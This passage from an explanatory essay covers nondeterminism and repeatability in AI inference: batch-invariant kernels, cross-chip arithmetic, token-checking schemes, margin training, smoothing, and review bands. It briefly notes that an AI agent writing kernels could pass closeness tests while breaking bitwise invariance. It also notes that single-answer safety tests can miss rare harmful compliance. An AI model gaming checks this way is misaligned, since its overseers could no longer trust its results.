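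Critics mostly accept the physics but dispute how much it matters. *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* argues that these limits wouldn't stop an AI from outsmarting humanity. A comment on the LessWrong version of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* suggests that a capable system would choose plans that don't depend on unpredictable events. A comment on *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball* argues that someone who can control an outcome has less need to forecast it. For example, a pinball player who can use a flipper to correct the ball's path after three bounces doesn't have to know where it will be after 12.

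AI Impacts notes that people can often still predict something about a chaotic system. A casino can estimate its yearly income from roulette quite accurately, even though nobody can say where the ball will land. Similarly, the bank whose update shifts scores up or down at random by 0.001 can predict roughly how many decisions will flip, but not which ones. About 400 applications could flip, each with a 50% chance. If the shifts are independent, the expected number of flips is 200 with a standard deviation of √(400 × ¼) = 10, so the bank can be about 95% sure that the total will be between 180 and 220.

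Forecasting the total number of flips works only if the flips are largely independent and future cases resemble past ones. If 2,000 applications all score exactly at the threshold of 0.80, a single rounding error can flip all of them or none, and the total is as hard to predict as any one decision. Even an accurate forecast of the total doesn't help an applicant predict whether she will get a loan.

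Predictions in pinball are limited by details of the ball's position that no one can measure. A computer's memory has no such hidden details, since every bit is either 0 or 1 and anyone with access can copy it. But which requests share a batch can depend on exactly when each user presses a key, which nobody can forecast for a busy server. The server can still log the batch afterwards, so an auditor may be able to replay the output exactly, even if no one could have predicted it.

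## Remedies and their limits

An auditor with a complete log can replay an output. Engineers can also prevent many flips by removing the perturbation, rechecking the steps where it matters, training the model to have wider margins, averaging over many outputs, or changing what happens to cases near the threshold.

### Adding numbers in a fixed order

Batch-invariant kernels remove the perturbation caused by server load. Thinking Machines rewrote the three operations that contain long sums. In normalization, each request's sum stays on one core even if other cores are idle. In matrix multiplication, the software uses the same configuration for every batch size, which makes it about 20% slower than NVIDIA's library. Attention is harder because a long text takes too long unless the kernel splits it among several cores. An ordinary kernel varies the number of pieces with the load, but the batch-invariant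 version fixes their size, so it always divides 1,000 earlier tokens into three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

In the first speed test, one GPU wrote 1,000 replies of about 100 tokens each. This took 26 seconds with vLLM's ordinary kernels, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds after Thinking Machines improved the attention kernel. vLLM and a similar program, SGLang, have since added batch-invariant modes. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, found that SGLang's mode processed 24% to 36% fewer tokens per second. The slowdown also affects users who don't need repeatable answers. In one test, a server handled 11 requests at 931 tokens per second. When one of the 11 needed a repeatable answer, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and the speed fell to 415 tokens per second.

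Another approach is to keep the ordinary kernels but always give them a batch of the same shape. In most kernels, the order of addition depends only on the shape, so a request gets the same result whatever the other requests contain. *CoRun* (2026) processes each prompt separately, then generates tokens in a batch with a fixed number of slots, using padding to fill any empty ones. In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) built a similar system for comparison, which took more than three times as long as ordinary batching. Their own method lets prompts share a batch in rows of fixed width. It was less than 1% slower than ordinary batching and about 2.2 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant mode, but it guarantees identical results only while the batch size, chip and software stay the same.

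Qi and colleagues also found that fixing the batch was not always enough. On an H100 chip, NVIDIA's default attention routine produced different text for the same prompt even when the server processed it alone. At one token, a logit changed from 24.625 to 24.5, a single BF16 rounding step, and the top two tokens swapped ranks. The variation stopped when the researchers turned the routine off.

Batch invariance can also disappear during maintenance. Developers now use AI agents to write faster kernels, and the usual tests check whether a new kernel's results are numerically close to those of a reference. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) points out that such a test doesn't show that the kernel's results are bitwise identical at every batch size. An agent could therefore write a kernel that passes the test but breaks batch invariance.

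### Agreement between different chips

Batch-invariant kernels don't make different types of chip produce the same output. To address this, Yuan and colleagues developed LayerCast, which produced the FP32 results in the earlier comparison of three GPUs. It stores the weights in BF16 and converts each layer's weights to FP32 just before using them. This takes 34% less memory than running everything in FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of outputs diverged between setups in their tests. But Chu and colleagues found that generation with LayerCast took 2.3 to 4.7 times as long as with BF16, depending on the model. LayerCast also lets the order of addition vary, so it makes the perturbation small but doesn't remove it.

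Cooper and colleagues designed ReproFuse to fix the order as well. Its kernels set the order of addition based only on the size of the tables they multiply. Ordinary software often tries several options on each chip and keeps the fastest. When the researchers ran such a search on three chips, it picked the same option on all three for only 3 of 9 table sizes. ReproFuse also avoids tensor cores, the GPU's specialized multiplication units, because their internal rounding is undocumented and differs between chip generations. This sacrifices much of a modern chip's speed. Even so, ReproFuse ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast, because it moves the weights through memory in 16 bits and converts them to FP32 only inside the multiplication.

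ReproFuse's matrix multiplications gave identical bits on all three chips in all seven test cases, while LayerCast's did so in none. With ReproFuse, only one problem across the 12 combinations of model and problem set still produced different texts on different chips. The cause was the attention kernel, which ReproFuse doesn't replace. The kernel's first-layer output on the H100 differed from its output on the other chips by about 0.00000006, and the difference grew in later layers. At one of 381,426 token positions, the H100 scored the top two tokens as exactly equal, while the other two chips separated them by 0.0000038 nats. The H100's tie-breaking rule picked the token that the other chips ranked second, though the final answer stayed the same. Flips are extremely rare at this level of precision, but only identical arithmetic throughout the network would rule them out.

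### Checking the tokens afterwards

Since most perturbations don't flip anything, a server can use fast arithmetic first and correct the exceptions. Gond and colleagues' system, LLM-42, generates a few dozen tokens as usual, then reruns them through the model in a batch of fixed shape. If the second run would have chosen a different token, the system keeps the text up to that point, takes the second run's token and continues from there. It also replaces the stored keys and values, because small differences in them could flip a later token.

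The second run is much faster than the first because the tokens already exist and the GPU can process them all at once. Checking more tokens together takes less time per token but wastes more work when one is wrong. The system had to regenerate 7% of all tokens when it checked 32 at a time and 46% when it checked 256. Gond and colleagues therefore check short stretches from several requests together. Even when every request needed a repeatable answer, LLM-42 was faster than SGLang's batch-invariant mode in seven of eight tests and 6% slower in the other.

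Chu and colleagues' MarginGate checks only the steps with a small margin, because tokens with wide enough margins can't flip. The threshold is difficult to choose. For each model, the researchers looked for the lowest threshold at which every answer on a set of mathematics problems matched the reference run.

| Model | Threshold (nats) | Steps checked | Extra time with MarginGate | Extra time with LLM-42 |
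|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 | 4.9% | 9% | 70% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 18.6% | 29% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4 | 15.1% | 24% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8 | 29.2% | 50% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 16 | 49.5% | 85% | 72% |

These thresholds are far above the margins at which flips typically occur, because a single missed flip can change the rest of an answer. For Llama-3.1-8B, a threshold of 0.5 nats required checking only 4% of steps and made 97.5% of answers match. Matching the remaining 2.5% required more than four times as many checks. Only about 0.5% of this model's steps flip, so MarginGate makes nearly 40 checks per flip to match every answer.

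For the DeepSeek model, MarginGate took longer than checking every token. LLM-42 can check 64 tokens in one pass, which probably saves more time than skipping half the steps. The 16-nat threshold is puzzling because the top token is then almost 9 million times as probable as the second, so ordinary rounding shouldn't be able to flip it. Something other than near-ties may cause these flips, as well as this model's flips to very low-ranked tokens. MarginGate's thresholds come from a limited set of tests, so a flip above the threshold could still occur in new text. LLM-42 avoids this risk by checking every token.

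Du and colleagues use the margin to make a correction that takes less computation than repeating the whole step. At near-ties, their program recomputes only the logits in FP32. It did this at about 1% of steps, which added less than 4% to the running time. Agreement between BF16 and FP16 rose by 22 percentage points for TinyLlama, 36 for a Llama model and only 3 for a Qwen model, though the same Qwen model gained 14 or 20 points on other chips.

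The benefit disappeared once the batch size reached 8. A larger batch changes the order of addition throughout the network, so correcting only the logits no longer makes the two runs match. Du and colleagues also ran the BF16 and FP16 versions side by side and used FP32 whenever they disagreed. All the answers then matched, but this took about twice the compute.

### Training a model to have wider margins

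Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tried to reduce the number of near-ties by fine-tuning the model. They added a penalty to the usual training objective,

λ · max(0, m − margin),

where m is the desired margin and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With m = 1.5 nats and λ = 1, a token with a margin of 1.1 adds a penalty of 0.4, and one with a margin of 3 adds nothing. They based m on the hardware. For the strongest version, they measured how far batching shifts the margins, took the value that 99.9% of shifts stay below and doubled it.

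The penalty applies to the model's own top two tokens, even when both are wrong. An earlier version instead raised the correct token's score. If that token ranked third or seventh, training often moved it close to the top token and created a new near-tie, so the median margin fell from 1.125 to 0.625 nats.

They fine-tuned a Qwen model with about half a billion weights on school mathematics problems, with and without the penalty.

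| Desired margin (nats) | Token flips | Accuracy | Median margin at a flip (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 197 | 35.9% | 0.125 |
| 0.375 | 177 | 34.7% | 0.125 |
| 0.75 | 139 | 33.5% | 0.125 |
| 1.5 | 128 | 33.1% | 0.125 |

The strongest penalty reduced flips by 35% and lowered accuracy by 2.9 percentage points. It reduced the share of answers that changed with the batch size from 54% to 38%. The weakest penalty reduced flips by only 10% and lowered accuracy by 1.3 points, a drop that could be due to chance.

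This method can't guarantee repeatable answers, because it makes small margins rarer without eliminating them, and the hardware's perturbations stay the same size. The benefit also didn't carry over to programming problems. The experiments cover only small models, so the trade-off might be better or worse in large ones. But since a fine-tuned model runs at its usual speed, even a partial reduction in flips could be useful where a few are tolerable.

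### Averaging over models

Retraining changes scores much more than rounding does, and fixing the order of addition doesn't help an applicant whose result depends on which model the bank happened to train. The bank could train several models, called an ensemble, and average their scores. If the scores vary independently with standard deviation σ, the average of 25 models has a standard deviation of σ/5.

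If an applicant's average score across retrained models is one standard deviation (σ) above the threshold, two single models will give her different decisions 27% of the time. Two ensembles that each average 25 models would do so less than once in a million times, because an ensemble's score varies only a fifth as much, which puts her five of its standard deviations above the threshold. But an applicant only 0.2σ above the threshold would still get different decisions from two ensembles 27% of the time. Using 25 times the computation reduces the group at risk to a fifth of its size, and someone exactly at the threshold still has a 50% chance of either result. Averaging also does not correct mistakes that all the models share.

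### Randomized smoothing

A classifier can also average over noisy copies of one input. In randomized smoothing, the program adds random noise to an image many times, classifies every copy and outputs the most common label. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proved that no change to the image smaller than a certain length can alter this label. The length, called the certified radius, is

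R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p_A is the probability of the most common label and p_B is that of the runner-up. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the curve below it.

Suppose σ is 0.5, with pixel values from 0 to 1, and 90% of the noisy copies are labeled "cat" and 10% "dog". Since Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) = −1.28, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64. Moving the image by a distance d moves every noisy copy by d/σ standard deviations. The formula comes from the worst case, in which this move lowers the share of "cat" to Φ(1.28 − d/σ), which reaches 50% when d = 0.64.

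A radius of 0.64 is small for a photo of 224 by 224 pixels. Spread evenly over all the pixel values, it allows each one to change by less than half the smallest step in an ordinary image file. Turning a single black pixel white is a change of length √3, or about 1.73, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. The smoothed classifier also has a decision boundary. If the shares are 51% and 49%, the radius falls to about 0.013, and at a tie it is zero.

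The program can't measure p_A and p_B exactly, so it estimates them from a sample and uses cautious bounds, as *Position* (2025) describes. If 900 of 1,000 copies get the label "cat", the lower bound on the true share is only about 87% at 99.9% confidence, which reduces the radius in the example to about 0.56. *LipNeXt* (2026) notes that certifying an image usually takes thousands to tens of thousands of runs of the model, and that up to 0.1% of certificates may be wrong.

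Randomized smoothing also requires a classifier that can handle noisy inputs. According to *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026), a model trained without noise certifies far fewer images correctly, but training with noise makes it less accurate on clean images. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) describes a way to certify existing classifiers without retraining them, in which a second model cleans each noisy copy of the input before the classifier sees it. The guarantee still applies only to the smoothed system, not to the original classifier. *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (2026) gives physics simulations as a case where this rules out the method, because users need the original model's predictions.

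### Sending close cases to a person

A bank can also have a person decide close cases. Under Chow's rule, which C. K. Chow derived for machines that read printed characters, the system should refer a case to a person whenever the expected cost of a review is lower than that of either automatic decision.

In the earlier example, a repaid loan earns the bank $1,000 and a default loses it $4,000. If p is the probability of repayment, approving has an expected cost of $4,000 · (1 − p) and refusing has an expected cost of $1,000 · p in lost profit. Both equal $800 at the threshold of 0.8. Suppose a review costs $700 in total, including the reviewer's time and remaining mistakes. Refusing is cheaper than a review when p is below 0.7, and approving is cheaper than a review when p is above 0.825. The system refers applications in between to a reviewer. If the density of scores is 2 throughout this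 range, it refers a quarter of all applications.

The review band also has edges, so a rounding error at 0.825 can determine whether a person looks at the application. If the bank adds a second band for cases close to the edge of the first, that band has edges too. Lamport's driver at the railway crossing has the same problem, since he can't always decide whether a case is hard.

An error at either edge of the review band costs less on average than one at a single threshold, but the band can cause enough extra errors to cancel the saving. Suppose an update lowers all 100,000 scores by 0.001. With a single threshold, about 200 approvals become refusals, at an average cost to the bank of $2.50 each, or about $500 in total. With the review band, about 200 applications move from approval to review, at an average cost of $2.00 each, and another 200 move from review to refusal, at an average cost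 of $0.50 each, which also comes to about $500.

The applicants can still benefit. If reviewers approve 80% of applicants near the upper edge and 30% near the lower edge, 40 of the first 200 lose their loans and 60 of the other 200 do, for a total of 100 instead of 200. The total falls only because reviewers approve different shares at the two edges, and it would be 200 again if the shares were the same. A narrow band therefore does little to reduce the number of reversed decisions, because its edges are close together. Reviewers may still make better decisions if they have information that the model lacks.

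Small changes can also flip the decision whether to run a check, but this doesn't change the output if the check and the automatic decision agree at that threshold. For example, rounding can push a token's margin across MarginGate's threshold of 4 nats, so that one run checks the token and another doesn't. At a margin that wide, the check normally confirms the same token, so the text stays the same.

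A lottery would remove the sharp cutoff without involving a reviewer. The bank could raise the chance of approval steadily from 0% at a score of 0.75 to 100% at 0.85. Lowering every score by 0.001 would then reduce the chance of approval by 1 percentage point for about 20,000 people. The expected number of lost approvals would still be 200, but no one's chance would change by more than 1 percentage point.

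### Different thresholds for switching on and off

A system that makes the same decision repeatedly can use a separate threshold for each direction of change, a technique called hysteresis. A thermostat might turn the heating on below 19 °C and off above 21 °C, so that it doesn't switch constantly around 20 °C.

Suppose a bank freezes an account when its fraud score reaches 0.8, and one account's daily score varies randomly around 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.01. With one threshold, the account's status would change on about half the days. If the bank unfreezes an account only when the score falls below 0.7, this account stays frozen, because 0.7 is ten standard deviations below its average score.

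Hysteresis makes an account's status depend on its past scores. Two accounts with a score of 0.75 can have different statuses because one of them once reached 0.8, so an auditor needs that history to reproduce the decision. A single rounding error may also freeze an account for months. Hysteresis doesn't help with a first decision, such as a new loan application, but it could reduce reversals after retraining if the bank let existing approvals stand unless the new score was clearly lower.

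### Repeatable answers to slightly different questions

A system that does identical arithmetic on every run always gives the same answer to the same input, but changing one character of the input can still change the answer. Fixing the order of addition barely moves the decision boundary. An applicant just below the threshold is now refused every time, even though someone with almost the same application is approved every time.

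For the same reason, ReproFuse couldn't prevent the differences that a new date in the prompt caused in Cooper and colleagues' tests. No kernel can undo the effect of a missing accent either, because omitting the accent changes the numbers that enter the network. Smoothing and wider margins can make some nearby inputs produce the same output, which bit-for-bit repeatability alone can't do.

People can also mistake repeatability for reliability. If a company asks its model the same question 100 times and gets the same answer each time, the test doesn't show how the model would respond to a rephrased question or whether the answer is correct.

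### Whether models should be deterministic

Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stochastic CHAOS* that deterministic output is the wrong goal for language models. A language model assigns probabilities to many possible texts, and they think reducing these to one answer hides the model's uncertainty.

- A single deterministic test underestimates both what a model can do and how easily it fails when the wording changes.
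- Abilities that appear as models get larger can be invisible when each model gives only its most probable answer.
- Methods that sample several lines of reasoning and compare the results work worse if every line is the same.
- Rare dangerous answers appear only when testers sample many times.

Suppose a model complies with a harmful request in 5% of sampled answers, and those answers start with a different token than its refusals do. Greedy decoding would produce a refusal every time, and a tester who relied on it would conclude that the model is safe.

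But these are mainly arguments against greedy decoding and tests with a single answer, not against repeatable arithmetic. Joshi and colleagues themselves distinguish deliberate sampling from numerical noise. A server can do its arithmetic identically every time and still sample. Gond and colleagues describe how SGLang does this by computing the random numbers from a seed, so the same prompt and seed always give the same text. A tester can use 1,000 seeds, find about 50 harmful answers and reproduce each one exactly.

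Rounding noise is also a poor substitute for sampling. If the choice between refusing and complying depends on one token, with probabilities of 95% and 5%, the margin is 2.9 nats. A typical BF16 shift between chips is about 0.06 nats, so rounding would almost never produce the second option. Because rounding changes the output only at near-ties, it doesn't give a sensible estimate of the model's uncertainty elsewhere.

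Joshi and colleagues accept that identical output is useful for debugging, for testing whether a software update has changed anything, and for some scientific audits. In Rane's experiment, restarting the server changed about a quarter of the responses. An engineer who compares 100 responses before and after an update would expect about 25 to differ even if the update did nothing. With repeatable arithmetic, even one changed response would be worth investigating.

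Repeatable arithmetic can also keep reinforcement learning stable. Thinking Machines trained a model on mathematics problems, using one program to generate answers and another to learn from them. Performance collapsed partway through training when the two programs rounded differently, but not when their results matched bit for bit. A statistical correction for the mismatch also prevented the collapse, so identical arithmetic was not necessary.

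For everyday use, Joshi and colleagues recommend two weaker goals. The distribution of answers should stay the same across runs and machines, and the meaning should stay the same even if the wording varies. These goals are more suitable than identical text for a chatbot that helps with writing. They are less useful to an auditor investigating a particular refusal, who needs to know what the system did in that case.

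LLM-42 lets each request specify whether its answer must be repeatable, so a provider doesn't have to make the same choice for every user. In a test with 11 requests, one of which needed a repeatable answer, the server produced 911 tokens per second, about 2% fewer than when none did.
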